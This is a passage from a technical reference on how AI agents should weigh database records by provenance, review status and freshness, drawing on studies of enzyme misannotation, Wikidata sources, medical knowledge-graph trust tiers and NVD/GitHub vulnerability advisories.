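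Errors are also hard to correct when an entry does not name its source, because nobody can trace a correction from the source to the copies. GenBank NR is an archive of what researchers submitted, so its staff usually cannot change a submitter's annotation. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 sequences they had found to be mislabeled, and 96% still had the same functional label. They recommend adding evidence codes, which are short machine-readable labels for the kind of evidence behind an annotation.

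Agreement among databases can be weak evidence because labels may be copied from one database to another. For one enzyme family, the error rates in GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG were 18%, 17% and 14%, and the databases shared many identical sequences with identical labels. An agent that finds the same function in all three may be seeing copies of a single guess. Any system that counts each database as a vote has to correct for this copying.

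An agent can reduce the harm from overprediction by giving a less specific answer. If the evidence shows only that a protein belongs to the enolase superfamily, the agent can report that without specifying the exact reaction. The same approach works for an imported vulnerability advisory, which may correctly report a flaw in a package but list the wrong affected versions.

### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

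Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested enzymes' database labels by making the proteins. They chose S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, a class of enzymes that act on substances such as lactate. They took the sequences from the 2017 version of BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted annotations from UniProt.

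BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but only 17 had experimental support or a curated entry based on it. Over 90% of the sequences came from bacteria, while 14 of the 17 well-supported ones came from organisms such as plants and animals. Most of the labels therefore depended on comparisons with distant relatives, and 79% of the sequences shared less than a quarter of their amino acids with the closest well-supported enzyme.

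The researchers selected 122 varied sequences and produced the proteins in *E. coli*. Of these, 65 dissolved and could be tested. Twenty-four of the 65 had the domain found in all known enzymes of this class, and 14 of those 24 carried out the expected reaction.

The other 41 proteins lacked the domain. Six of them acted on only one of the six test substances, although enzymes of this class normally act on several. The others were inactive or showed no consistent pattern. Further tests on the group found four different enzyme activities that did not match the label.

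Sequences without the usual domain made up 78% of the class, so Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the labels were probably wrong. They inferred this about more than 800 sequences from 41 proteins. Some proteins may have been inactive only because they folded incorrectly in the bacteria, which the researchers did not check. But the missing domain, the low similarity and the other activities all support their conclusion.

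The original mistake may have come from an experiment. When researchers discovered one of these other enzymes, they wrongly described it as an oxidase, and it was assigned to this class. Rembeza and Engqvist suggest that software then gave similar proteins the same label. By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11, and the share of probable errors had risen to 87%.

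Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a new enzyme for a lactate sensor. In the 2019 data, a sequence chosen at random from this class would have had only a 13% chance of containing the right domain. The agent could greatly improve its odds by checking for the domain first. That information was already in UniProt, so the agent would not need to wait for a curator to review the entry.

Rembeza and Engqvist also computationally analyzed about 5.3 million representative sequences from all the enzyme classes in BRENDA. About 18% of the sequences did not have the same domains as any well-supported enzyme in their class. This is a warning sign rather than a measured error rate, because some of these proteins may do what their labels say and some sequences may be incomplete.

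The researchers also ran two alternative annotation programs on the sequences from the class they had tested. The programs agreed better with the experiments than BRENDA did, but made predictions for only 74% and 59% of the sequences. Both also missed two of the activities that laboratory tests had confirmed. For an agent, a missing prediction may still be more useful than a wrong one, because it shows that the function is unknown.

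The enzyme records in these two studies date from 2006 to 2019. UniProt has since changed its automatic annotation methods and which proteins it includes, so the error rates may not apply to TrEMBL today. Removing redundant proteins does not by itself correct the labels on the ones that remain.

### What "reviewed" means in Swiss-Prot

Curators can review a Swiss-Prot entry even if no one has studied that protein in a laboratory. UniProt assigns each entry one of five levels of evidence that the protein exists. In November, only 21.2% of Swiss-Prot entries had evidence at the protein level, such as detection of the protein in a laboratory. Another 9.4% had evidence only that cells make the corresponding RNA. For 66.9%, UniProt inferred the protein's existence from its similarity to a related protein, and the remaining 2.5% were predicted or uncertain.

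These levels concern whether the protein exists, not what it does. A laboratory can detect a protein without learning its function, so the 21.2% figure doesn't measure the share of entries with an experimentally tested function. To find out whether anyone has tested the function, an agent has to check the evidence for that particular annotation.

An inference that a curator has checked can still be accurate, as the low error rates in Swiss-Prot suggest. The curator can consider whether two proteins are similar enough to share a function, while simple copying software may ignore this. But the reviewed label is the same whether the evidence is an experiment or a well-judged comparison. GitHub's label is similarly limited because it does not cover whether a patch works.

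The date of an entry's last change does not reliably show recent review either. In the November release, UniProt revised the annotations of 506,048 existing Swiss-Prot entries, about 88% of the total. Most of these were probably bulk changes, because curators could not have reread half a million entries between two releases.

### References in Wikidata

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as three-part statements, such as "Diego Velázquez, date of birth, 1599". The parts are a subject, a property, and either a value or another item. Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph that volunteers and automated programs maintain. Search engines and voice assistants use its data.

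Wikidata does not divide its statements into reviewed and unreviewed sections. Its rules require a reference for nearly every statement and allow conflicting statements if each has one. An agent therefore has to judge a statement largely by its source. Wikidata stores references separately from statements, so a query for Velázquez's date of birth can return the date without its source unless the agent requests both.

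In *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages*, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) assessed whether these references were "relevant", meaning they supported the statement, and "authoritative", meaning they met Wikipedia's standards for a reliable source. Online workers checked whether a sample of sources supported the statements and identified each source's type of publisher, which the researchers used to decide whether it was authoritative. The researchers then trained models to extend the assessment to the rest of Wikidata.

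Overall, the references were relevant and authoritative, but those imported from Wikipedia were highly relevant and not authoritative. A Wikipedia article may contain the fact in question, but its articles do not qualify as reliable sources under Wikipedia's own rules, because anyone can edit them.

Copying can also be circular. Wikipedia uses Wikidata to fill in the summary boxes beside its articles. An error could pass from one article into Wikidata and then into the summary box of another article, where an agent might mistake the copy for independent confirmation. If a Wikidata reference leads to Wikipedia, the agent should look for the source the article cites.

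Finding the source of a Wikidata statement can take more than one step. Only 60% of references included a direct web address. The others pointed elsewhere in Wikidata, such as to an item representing a book, or gave an identifier to look up in another database. A tool that returns only web addresses would make statements that rely on these other references appear unsourced.

The study covered only statements with references and did not measure how many were true. A relevant, authoritative source can still be wrong or out of date. The study's two measures are still more informative than a count of references, because they separate whether a source supports a statement from whether the source is reliable.

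### Tiers in a rare-disease knowledge graph

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues built HEG-TKG, a knowledge graph that gives each medical statement a trust tier (*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). It covers six rare nerve and muscle diseases, grouped into three pairs that doctors can easily confuse. It also records when symptoms usually appear, such as the age at which children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk.

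The graph starts from a curated backbone of 101 statements taken from clinical guidelines and expert-maintained medical databases. One researcher wrote the programs that extracted them, and nobody else checked the result at the time. Language models then extracted thousands more statements from the abstracts of medical papers. If a paper contradicts the backbone, the graph keeps the backbone statement. This rule protects the graph from extraction errors but could also preserve an outdated guideline.

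The next table shows the three tiers. The last column comes from an audit of 200 claims in the system's answers, described below.

| Tier | How a statement qualifies | Confidence | Statements in the graph | Audited claims directly supported by the cited abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | It is in the backbone, or extraction from a paper confirmed a backbone statement | 0.95 | 231 | 0 of 7 |
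| Silver | At least two models extracted it, or at least two papers support it | 0.85 | 629 | 28 of 77 |
| Bronze | One model extracted it from one paper | 0.70 | 5,456 | 78 of 116 |

Ahmed and colleagues assigned the confidence values by rule rather than measuring them. If 0.70 were a true probability, about 1,600 of the bronze statements would be wrong, but the study provides no evidence for or against that number. An agent should treat the values as a ranking and not calculate with them.

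A record can reach the silver tier through agreement between two models or between two papers. If two models extract the same statement from one abstract, the extraction is probably correct, but the paper could still be wrong. Two independent papers that make the same statement are evidence about the disease itself. An agent that sees only "silver" cannot tell which kind of agreement the record has.

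In the audit, GPT-4.1 compared each of the 200 claims with the abstract of the paper cited for it. The reported 99% agreement includes the 53% of claims that the abstracts directly supported and the 46% that they neither stated nor contradicted. The remaining two claims contradicted their abstracts. GPT-4.1 had also written the answers being audited, so a different model or a human checker would have been more independent.

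Gold claims had the lowest rate of direct support, but they were not necessarily the least accurate. Five of the seven cited the same treatment guideline, whose abstract describes its scope without giving details. The full text may well support those claims. The other two cited a paper about a different disease, a mistake that a neurologist on the study's panel had also noticed. Seven claims are too few to establish an error rate for the tier, but they do show that a gold claim can cite the wrong source.

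Ahmed and colleagues also compared three ways of answering 36 clinical questions with GPT-4.1. In the first, the model had no sources. In the second, it used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant text and gives it to the model as context. In the third, it received statements from the graph, with tiers and PubMed identifiers, the numbers that point to individual medical papers. Only the graph-based answers contained citations that could be checked.

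The experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that traceable answers require a graph structure. The RAG version received passages without PubMed identifiers, so it had none to cite. It was instructed to name sources such as "GeneReviews" where possible, while the graph version was instructed to preserve the identifiers. A fair test would attach an identifier to every passage. The experiment also did not test the graph without tier labels, so it cannot show whether the labels affected the answers.

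Three neurologists rated the graph-based answers as easier to verify than the answers without sources, by 0.67 to 1.65 points on a five-point scale. Language models acting as judges initially gave similar verifiability scores to the graph-based answers (4.59), the RAG answers (4.58) and the answers without sources (4.34). After the judges received the results of a PubMed check, the scores for the RAG answers and the answers without sources fell below 1.5. This drop is unsurprising because the new instructions told the judges to give low scores to answers without valid identifiers. The first round is more informative because it suggests that these models, which are now old, could not judge verifiability from the text alone.

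In a final test, the researchers inserted 15 false statements into the evidence, for example by swapping the antibodies associated with two diseases. GPT-4.1 still gave the correct answer in 12 cases (80%). It gave a contradictory answer in one case and repeated the false statement in two. With so few cases, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be from 55% to 93%.

Both clear failures involved treatment. In one, the model repeated the claim that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are a standard treatment. Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 false statements as detectable because a reader could trace each one to its cited source, but that helps only if the reader follows the citation before acting.

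The researchers credit medical knowledge from training, not the tiers, for the model's resistance. That protection would be much weaker for a vulnerability published last week, which would not be in the training data. The model could also reject a correct new record because it conflicted with something learned in training.

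## Recording origin, review and evidence in each entry

An agent can consider a record's history only if the database stores it and the tool returns it. An April 2026 advisory about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, illustrates why a single "reviewed" field is not enough. Airflow's documentation included an unsafe example, and anyone who copied it could let other users run code on their server.

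The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54550* (2026), has a separate section for each organization that contributed to it. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Airflow, rated the flaw "Low" and explained that Airflow releases are not affected, but it also listed every version below 3.2.0 in the field for affected versions. CISA then added its own section with a severity score of 8.1 ("High").

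GitHub imported the record on April 16 and published its review about seven hours later, according to the change log on GitHub (2026). In the reviewed advisory, GitHub listed every Airflow version before 3.2.0 as affected and kept the "High" rating, but left in place a description of the flaw as low-severity and the releases as unaffected. GitHub later withdrew the advisory because only example code had the flaw. Corgea, a security company, includes that explanation in its copy of the entry, *Withdrawn Advisory*.

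Another copy, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2353* (2026), gives the 8.1 score without naming CISA as its source. An agent reading this copy would see that the description and score conflict, but not that they came from different organizations. If the entry recorded the origin of each field, the agent could see that the software's maintainer had rated the flaw "Low" and then check whether the project had copied the example.

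### Fields to return with each record

A database tool should return these fields along with the record's content.

| Field | What it contains | What an agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Who first made the claim | Judging the source's knowledge and interests |
| Import path | Each database the record passed through | Recognizing two copies of one report |
| Method of production | Whether a person wrote it, or which program or model extracted it | Anticipating likely errors |
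| Reviewer and criteria | Who checked the record, and against what | Judging how demanding the review was |
| Review date | When the review finished | Finding changes since then |
| Scope of review | Which parts the reviewer did and did not check | Deciding whether the review covers the user's question |
| Evidence type | For example, an experiment, a code change or a comparison with similar records | Deciding whether to check the evidence directly |
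| Conflicting records | Identifiers of records that disagree | Looking further before answering |

The reviewer field has to distinguish people from models. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGG, a system that builds knowledge graphs from documents. The "domain experts" that approve, revise or reject each fact in MAGG are language models. An agent that saw only "approved by a domain expert" would probably treat the fact as checked by a person.

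GitHub reviewed the Airflow advisory in a batch with three others, and all four review times fall within a single minute. The timestamps probably mark when GitHub recorded the results, so they can't show how long anyone spent on each review.

Many databases lack the last field in the table, the one for records that disagree. For example, GitHub stores its advisories in the *Open Source Vulnerability format*, which has fields for other identifiers of the same flaw and for related flaws but none for such records, so an operator would have to add one.

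### The two quillparse advisories as tool results

With these fields, the tool could return the reviewed quillparse advisory like this:

```
id: QUILL-1
claim: Attackers can read files in versions before 2.4.0.
       Version 2.4.0 fixes this.
original_source: package maintainer
import_path: repository advisory -> GitHub
produced_by: person
review: done
reviewer: GitHub curator (person)
review_date: 2025-03-11
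review_covered: validity, description, package
review_did_not_cover: whether the fix works, version 2.4.1
evidence: code change that made the fix
conflicts_with: QUILL-2
```

And the imported one like this:

```
id: QUILL-2
claim: The fix in 2.4.0 is incomplete.
       Versions through 2.4.1 are still vulnerable.
original_source: outside researcher
import_path: CVE record -> NVD -> GitHub
produced_by: unknown
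review: not done
reason_not_reviewed: unknown
evidence: script meant to reproduce the attack
script_result: not run
fixed_version: unknown
conflicts_with: QUILL-1
```

The second result uses different words for different kinds of gap. "Not done" records the known fact that GitHub has not reviewed the advisory, while "unknown" means that the database lacks the information. A script that nobody has run is different from one that failed, and a flaw whose fixed version is unknown may still have a fix.

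Databases often blur these distinctions. Another advisory in GitHub's April batch, also about Airflow, had two empty values before its review. The empty review date meant that nobody had reviewed it, and the empty severity rating meant that nobody had supplied one. Before review, all four advisories also had an empty list of affected packages, which an agent could easily misread as "no packages are affected". The reviewers added a package to every list.

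An empty field can mean different things in the same database. GitHub leaves the fixed version out of malware advisories because a malicious package has no safe version. In an unreviewed vulnerability advisory, a missing fixed version usually means that nobody has filled in the field. An agent that doesn't know this might tell a developer to wait for a safe release of a malicious package.

Biological databases have explicit values for some of these cases. Gene Ontology, a project that describes what genes do in a standard vocabulary, has a code for "no biological data found". *No biological Data available (ND) evidence code* explains its use. A curator who looks for evidence about a gene and finds none can record that result, which distinguishes the gene from one that no curator has examined.

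### What existing schemes separate and merge

Operators don't have to invent all of this themselves, because the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a general model for provenance in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic elements: entities (things such as records), activities (such as importing or reviewing) and agents (whoever is responsible for an activity). "Agent" is broader here than in the rest of this reference, since it includes people and organizations.

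In PROV, each quillparse advisory is an entity, GitHub's review is an activity, and the curator is an agent associated with that activity. PROV can link an activity to a plan, which is well suited to holding the review criteria. It can also record provenance about provenance, such as who claimed that the review took place. PROV keeps these elements separate but contains no grades, so users have to decide what a record's history implies about its quality.

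Gene Ontology attaches an evidence code to each statement about a gene's function. The codes fall into six groups, including experimental evidence, computational evidence and automatically generated annotations. The *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns that the codes "are not statements of the quality of the annotation", because methods with the same code can differ in reliability.

According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, the codes do merge two other properties, how direct the evidence is and whether an expert curator reviewed it. The code for automatic annotations, for instance, means that software made the statement and no curator checked it. Gene Ontology adds that the method behind such annotations usually undergoes quality checks. Checking an import program is different from checking the individual records it imports, so an operator should record the two kinds of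 review separately.

ClinVar, a US archive of reports on whether genetic variants cause disease, gives its records zero to four stars. The stars reflect whether submitters disclosed their criteria and whether they agree, according to NCBI's *review status*. Three stars mean that an expert panel reviewed the variant, and four mean that the classification comes from a practice guideline.

One star in ClinVar can mean that a single laboratory classified the variant using stated criteria, or that several laboratories did so and disagreed. ClinGen's *Review Status*, which describes how another genetics project processes ClinVar's data, ranks both cases 1. A doctor would want to know which it is, so an agent should receive ClinVar's wording as well as the number of stars.

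Besides its references, each Wikidata statement has a rank, which editors can set to preferred, normal or deprecated. But "preferred" can mean that a value is more recent or that it has better support. Wikidata's usual shortcut for queries returns only the highest-ranked values, so if an editor has marked one birth date as preferred, an agent using the shortcut won't see the others or learn that sources disagree.

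Intelligence analysts in NATO countries grade the source and the information separately. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) describes the source, and a digit from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) describes the information. F and 6 look like the worst grades because they come last, but they mean that the analyst cannot judge. The imported quillparse advisory would start as F6. If an independent tester ran the script and read a protected file, the advisory could become F1, because the test would confirm the flaw even though the researcher's reliability was still unknown.

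Formats for sharing threat data do not always preserve both grades. MISP, an open-source sharing platform, provides tags for the letter and the digit. STIX, a standard format, has a single confidence field from 0 to 100. Its conversion table turns the digits 1 through 5 into 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. It leaves the field out for 6, which correctly treats "cannot be judged" as a missing value rather than zero. But the table has no conversion for the letter, so the source's grade is lost unless the sender records it elsewhere.

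### One number, ordered tiers or separate fields

A single number is the easiest format to sort and filter by, but very different records can have the same score. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) scores facts extracted from clinical guidelines with this formula:

score = 0.30 × model evidence + 0.20 × frequency + 0.50 × human review

The frequency part depends on how many guideline passages contain the fact. The human part is 1.0 if a person accepted the fact and 0.5 if only software validated it. The researchers set the weights in advance and did not fit them to data.

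Suppose a person has accepted a fact that has 0.5 for model evidence and 0.3 for frequency. Its score is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.71. A second fact, which no person has checked, has 1.0 for model evidence and 0.8 for frequency. Its score is 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.71. An agent that receives only the score cannot tell which fact a person reviewed.

*TCMaster* (2026), a knowledge graph of traditional Chinese medicine, stores a number and a source label separately. The five labels range from "authoritative" to "predicted" and include a separate one for facts that a language model extracted. Some of the numbers come from an outside database and reflect the evidence for each fact, while others are constants that TCMaster assigns to a whole category. When an imported fact lacks a source label, the software fills in the default for its category, so an agent can't tell an original label from a filled-in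 one.

Ordered tiers are easier to explain than numbers and don't suggest false precision, but they can merge different properties, as HEG-TKG's silver tier did. They work best when the detailed fields remain available. *SSKG Hub* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that extracts facts from corporate sustainability standards into a "draft" graph and moves them to a "certified" graph after expert review. Each fact keeps a link to its document and, where available, the page and sentence. The platform also logs who reviewed or edited the fact and when.

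In a test on one standard, 12 of the team's own experts reviewed 73 draft facts. They removed 24 (33%) and kept 49, some with edits. The platform marks removed facts as deleted but does not erase them, so if the importer extracts the same fact again, a reviewer can see that an expert has already rejected it. The experts checked each fact against the text of the standard, so "certified" means that the standard supports the fact.

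An operator should therefore store separate fields and use them to compute a tier for each query. QUILL-1 can then get a higher tier for a question about quillparse 2.3 than for one about 2.4.1, which a stored tier would not allow. The tool should also return the fields, so the agent can see why a record has its tier.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

MAGG, the system with language models as domain experts, calculates a confidence score for each fact it extracts:

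score = base confidence × evidence type × evidence strength + agreement adjustment

The evidence type scores 1.0 if the document states the fact, 0.85 if it implies the fact and 0.7 if the model has to infer it. A language model rates the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1. The adjustment is +0.15 if facts already in the graph support the new one, +0.1 if the new fact refines them, 0 if it is unrelated and −0.3 if it contradicts them.

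Suppose a model extracts a fact with a base confidence of 0.9. The document implies the fact, the evidence strength is 0.8, and the graph already contains support for it. The score is

0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.762

Facts that score at least 0.7 go on to the next stage without a vote. Facts from 0.35 up to 0.7 go to a vote among three language-model agents, and the system rejects anything lower.

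The adjustment can decide the outcome. With the same document and evidence, the fact in this example would score 0.612 and go to a vote if it had no support from the graph. If it contradicted the graph, it would score 0.312, and the system would reject it without a vote. An error already in the graph could therefore make the system more likely to accept similar errors and reject a correction.

The value 0.762 also does not mean that the fact has a 76.2% chance of being true. Bykampadi and colleagues chose the multipliers and adjustments by hand, and the formula can give scores above 1, the maximum for a probability. For example, an explicit, fully supported fact with a base confidence of 1.0 would score 1 × 1 × 1 + 0.15 = 1.15.

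The researchers did find signs that MAGG's review process helps. People who did not know which system each fact came from judged that the source text at least partly supported 34 of 40 facts admitted only by MAGG, compared with 25 of 40 admitted only by a simpler system without review. This is evidence about the whole process, but it does not test whether facts with a score near 0.76 are correct about 76% of the time.

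An operator could measure how accurate the scores are by having experts check a random sample of facts with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. If 60 out of 100 were correct, the estimated accuracy for that range would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The operator would repeat this for other ranges and replace the original scores with the measured rates. They would need to check again when using a new extraction model or importing a new kind of document.

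The experts also need to agree on what "correct" means. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) uses a confidence score to estimate how reliably software extracted a fact, and separately measures whether facts have supporting text. A fact can score well on both even if its source is wrong.

### Reviewing part of a record

A reviewer may check only one part of a record, such as the package name in an advisory. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that one error probability per fact is guaranteed to be enough for choosing what to review only if every review that touches a fact checks all of it.

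In a version of their example, the first fact has a 60% chance of containing both a wrong entity and a wrong relation, and a 40% chance of being correct. The second has a 40% chance of containing only a wrong entity. If a reviewer has time to check one entity, checking the one in the second fact has a 40% chance of fully correcting that fact. The reviewer might choose the first fact instead because its entity is more likely to be wrong, but correcting that entity would still leave the relation wrong.

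The difference also appeared in simulated reviews of facts that language models had extracted from documents. One method ranked entities by their chance of error multiplied by the number of facts that used them. It left 3.98 to 4.74 percentage points more of the original errors uncorrected than a method that estimated which reviews would completely repair a fact. The simulation assumed reviewers never make mistakes, so real reviews would probably remove fewer errors with either method.

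A partial review should not raise the tier of a whole record. If a curator checks only an advisory's package name, only that field should count as reviewed. The list of affected versions might still come from the submitter, and the severity score from CISA. To keep results short, a tool can return one default origin and review status for the record and list only the fields that differ.

### Grading summaries and derived facts

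Agents also produce new claims by combining records. Such a claim should get no higher a tier than its weakest necessary premise. Consider the claim "this project is safe from the quillparse flaw". It depends on three premises:

- The project uses version 2.4.1. The agent can confirm this in the project's files.
- Version 2.4.0 fixed the flaw. A reviewed advisory supports this, but the review did not test the fix.
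- Version 2.4.1 still has a working fix. Nobody has checked this.

The conclusion should therefore count as unchecked, even though the agent found the other two premises in good sources.

Probability theory supports this rule. The chance that several premises are all true cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely one is true, and it is often lower. If three independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For a long chain of uncertain premises, an operator may therefore want to set the tier below that of the weakest premise. The agent's reasoning can also be wrong even when all its premises are right.

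The rule applies only to premises that the conclusion needs. If the researcher's script works when the agent runs it against 2.4.1 in a safe test environment, the conclusion no longer depends on the researcher's reliability. When several independent lines of evidence support a claim, the agent can grade each by its weakest premise and use the highest grade. Three databases that copied one report count as one line of evidence.

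To apply the rule, the agent has to record which premises its answer is based on. PROV distinguishes material that an activity used from material that the result derives from. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, an agent may read ten advisories and base its answer on two. It should list only those two as premises, because an irrelevant record could lower the answer's tier.

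A summary with several claims needs a tier for each claim. A single tier based on the weakest claim would make the reliable ones look doubtful, while an average would make the weakest claim look more reliable than it is.

### How labels get lost

An agent can lose a label when it rewrites a record in its own words. It can easily shorten "An unreviewed report claims that 2.4.1 is vulnerable" to "2.4.1 is vulnerable" in a summary. Another agent that receives only the summary has no reason to look for the missing qualification.

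A system's instructions can cause the same loss. MAGG stores a reason and an audit record for each decision to admit a fact, but its instructions forbid the model that writes the final answer from mentioning experts or confidence scores. The system keeps an overall confidence value and the experts' responses in separate data, which another program could retrieve but a user who sees only the written answer could not.

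The problem lasts longer when agents save their conclusions for later tasks, as many do. Suppose an agent had read the Airflow advisory and saved the note "Airflow before 3.2.0 has a high-severity flaw" before GitHub withdrew the advisory. Weeks later, the agent could treat this note as established fact and start an unnecessary upgrade. The note would not include Apache's "Low" rating, and GitHub's withdrawal of the advisory would not update the note.

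A safer note would keep the claim with the record's identifier, the source of each important field, the review status and the date the agent read the record. Before acting on the note, the agent could use the identifier to fetch the current record and find that GitHub had withdrawn it. The software that manages the agent's memory should copy these fields directly from the tool result, because a model that writes the note from scratch may leave them out.

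## Detecting and handling stale records

A database's copy of a record stays the same when the facts change. To catch outdated records, an operator has to know which of a record's dates matter and have some way to notice changes.

### Four dates that can disagree

Wikipedia's article on the ice hockey player Jordan Harris listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses these two versions as an example of conflicting evidence. Suppose a person checked the older version soon after it appeared, and a database imported that version this week. The record then has four dates, though the dates of the check and the import are hypothetical.

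| Date | Older version of the article |
|---|---|
| When the fact held | August 2024 to July 2025 |
| When the source published it | August 30, 2024 |
| When the database imported it | December 1, 2026 |
| When a person last checked it | September 2, 2024 |

An agent that saw only the import date would think the record was a few days old, although Harris had changed teams more than a year earlier. Bulk imports can easily cause this mistake. When GitHub imported the NVD's older records in June 2022, entries for decades-old flaws were added to its database alongside entries for that month's new ones.

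The import date is still useful, because a copy cannot contain anything its source added later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines flaws from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding software flaws with AI. In an NVD download from September 10, 71% of the project's more recent CVEs had a list of affected products, and by October 28, 93% did. An agent searching the September copy by product would have missed more than a quarter of these flaws.

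A reviewed record can be more out of date than an unreviewed one. If another database imported the July 2025 version of the Harris article without checking it, its record would give the right team for August 2025, while the reviewed record would be wrong. The reviewed quillparse advisory has the same problem for questions about version 2.4.1.

Whether a record is too old also depends on the question. The older article is the right source for a question about Harris's team in October 2024. An agent therefore has to compare the period when a fact was true with the period the user is asking about, which may not be the present.

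### Calculating an expiry period

The simplest way to protect against stale records is to give each record an expiry period, after which someone has to check it again. The period should be shorter for types of records that become outdated faster.

Suppose that each month 2% of the records that are still correct become wrong, independently of their age and of each other. After n months, the share still correct is 0.98ⁿ. After a year it is

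0.98¹² ≈ 0.785

so about 21.5% of the records are wrong. If 5% were already wrong at the last check, the total would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.785, or about 25.5%.

An operator who wants no more than 10% of even the oldest records to be wrong needs 0.98ⁿ to be at least 0.9. The longest allowable interval is therefore ln 0.9 / ln 0.98, or about 5.2 months, so the operator should check each record every five months. For 10,000 records, this means 24,000 checks a year, compared with 10,000 with annual checks. If the annual checks were spread evenly over the year, about 11% of the records would be wrong at any given time.

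The 2% rate is only an illustration. An operator could estimate the actual rate by rechecking a random sample of records that someone last verified a year ago. If 10% had become inaccurate since then, the monthly rate would be about 0.9%.

A single error rate for a whole database can hide large differences between records. If half the records go wrong at 4% a month and the other half never change, the average rate starts at 2% a month, but after a year 39% of the first half are wrong. Rechecking every record on the same schedule would waste half the checks on records that never change. Changes also tend to come in groups, because a new release can make every record about a package out of date on the same day.

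### Detecting a change

An expiry period limits how long a record goes unchecked but does not detect changes. Other methods do, and each has gaps.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version number or content hash | A change in the text or code it covers | A change in the world that leaves the text as it was |
| Change notice from the source | Edits that the source announces | Changes the source does not know about, and lost notices |
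| Checking again on use | Any edit up to the moment of the answer | Errors that the source has not corrected |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from text. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a database can detect edits by storing a record's hash at the time of review and comparing it later. But a hash would not reveal that the reviewed quillparse advisory is stale, because the software has changed since the review while the advisory's text has stayed the same. The operator would also have to record which version of quillparse was newest at the time of review and compare it with the newest version now.

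According to its *CVE FAQs*, the NVD publishes a change log for every CVE, which programs can retrieve through its query interface. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of ways to prioritize vulnerabilities, uses this history to reconstruct records as they stood on past dates. An operator could use the same method to find out what information was available to an agent when it gave a wrong answer.

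A new record can also make an older one wrong without mentioning it, so the database may receive no notice that the older record is stale. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for this problem in agents' long-term memory, argues that earlier memory tests mostly measured whether a system could recover old information, not whether it detected that the information was no longer true.

Checking a record again each time it is used gives the most current answer but takes a query each time, so the system needs a way to decide when checking is worthwhile. Models have been poor at this. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,864 constructed conversations in which a user returns to something the agent has already looked up or done. The time that had passed varied, and people judged whether the agent should call a tool again. Even with a timestamp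 on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with those judgments, on a scale where guessing earns 50%.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, including when people saw no need for it. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect, but further training greatly improved the small models it was tested on. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. An operator does not have to rely on a model to decide when to refresh a record, because the database tool can fetch a new copy itself if the time since the last check exceeds the expiry period.

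### When an edit overtakes the NVD's analysis

NIST used to reanalyze a CVE record whenever someone edited it after enrichment. Since April, NIST has reanalyzed a record only if it knows of an edit that materially affects the details it added, or if a user asks and it agrees.

Suppose the first quillparse flaw has a CVE record. An NVD analyst lists versions before 2.4.0 as affected, and a second experienced team member checks the work, as the NVD's process requires. Later, the organization that wrote the record edits the description to include 2.4.1. The NVD copies the new description within 24 hours, but the analyst's version list stays the same. A tool that searches this list would report 2.4.1 as unaffected, even though the description in the same record includes it as affected.

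The NVD marks a record "Modified After Enrichment" when it has been edited since NIST added its details. The NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page explains that those details may need amendment and that staff do not routinely review them. The label does not show what changed. An added link would leave the version list as reliable as before, but a rewritten description might mean the list is less reliable. An agent can check the change log to see which fields were edited after enrichment.

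The NVD's query interface still gives the status as just "Modified". Before April, NIST intended to analyze records with this status again, but now it usually does not. A program written before the change could wait indefinitely for a second analysis. The NVD's FAQ page is also outdated and still says that records changed since their last analysis are a priority.

In April 2025, NIST stopped prioritizing updates to CVEs published before 2018 and marked them "Deferred", a change that could eventually affect 100,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Defers Pre-2018 CVEs to Tackle Growing Vulnerability Backlog*. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that 94,568 of the NVD's 332,207 CVEs had that status by February 2026. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would move the CVEs it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches. It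 also renamed the "Deferred" category "Not Scheduled", but the query interface kept the old name.

These moves confused even people who follow the database closely. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the number of "Not Scheduled" CVEs on the NVD's dashboard fell from 123,755 on April 15 to 46,788 on May 7, mostly in sudden drops of nearly 20,000. Jericho could not tell where the records had gone, but NIST's batches are the likely explanation. An agent that saw one of these records change status might conclude that someone had just edited or analyzed it, when NIST had only relabeled it. An importer should therefore store the date and reason for a status change, where the source provides them, and should not count the change as a new check.

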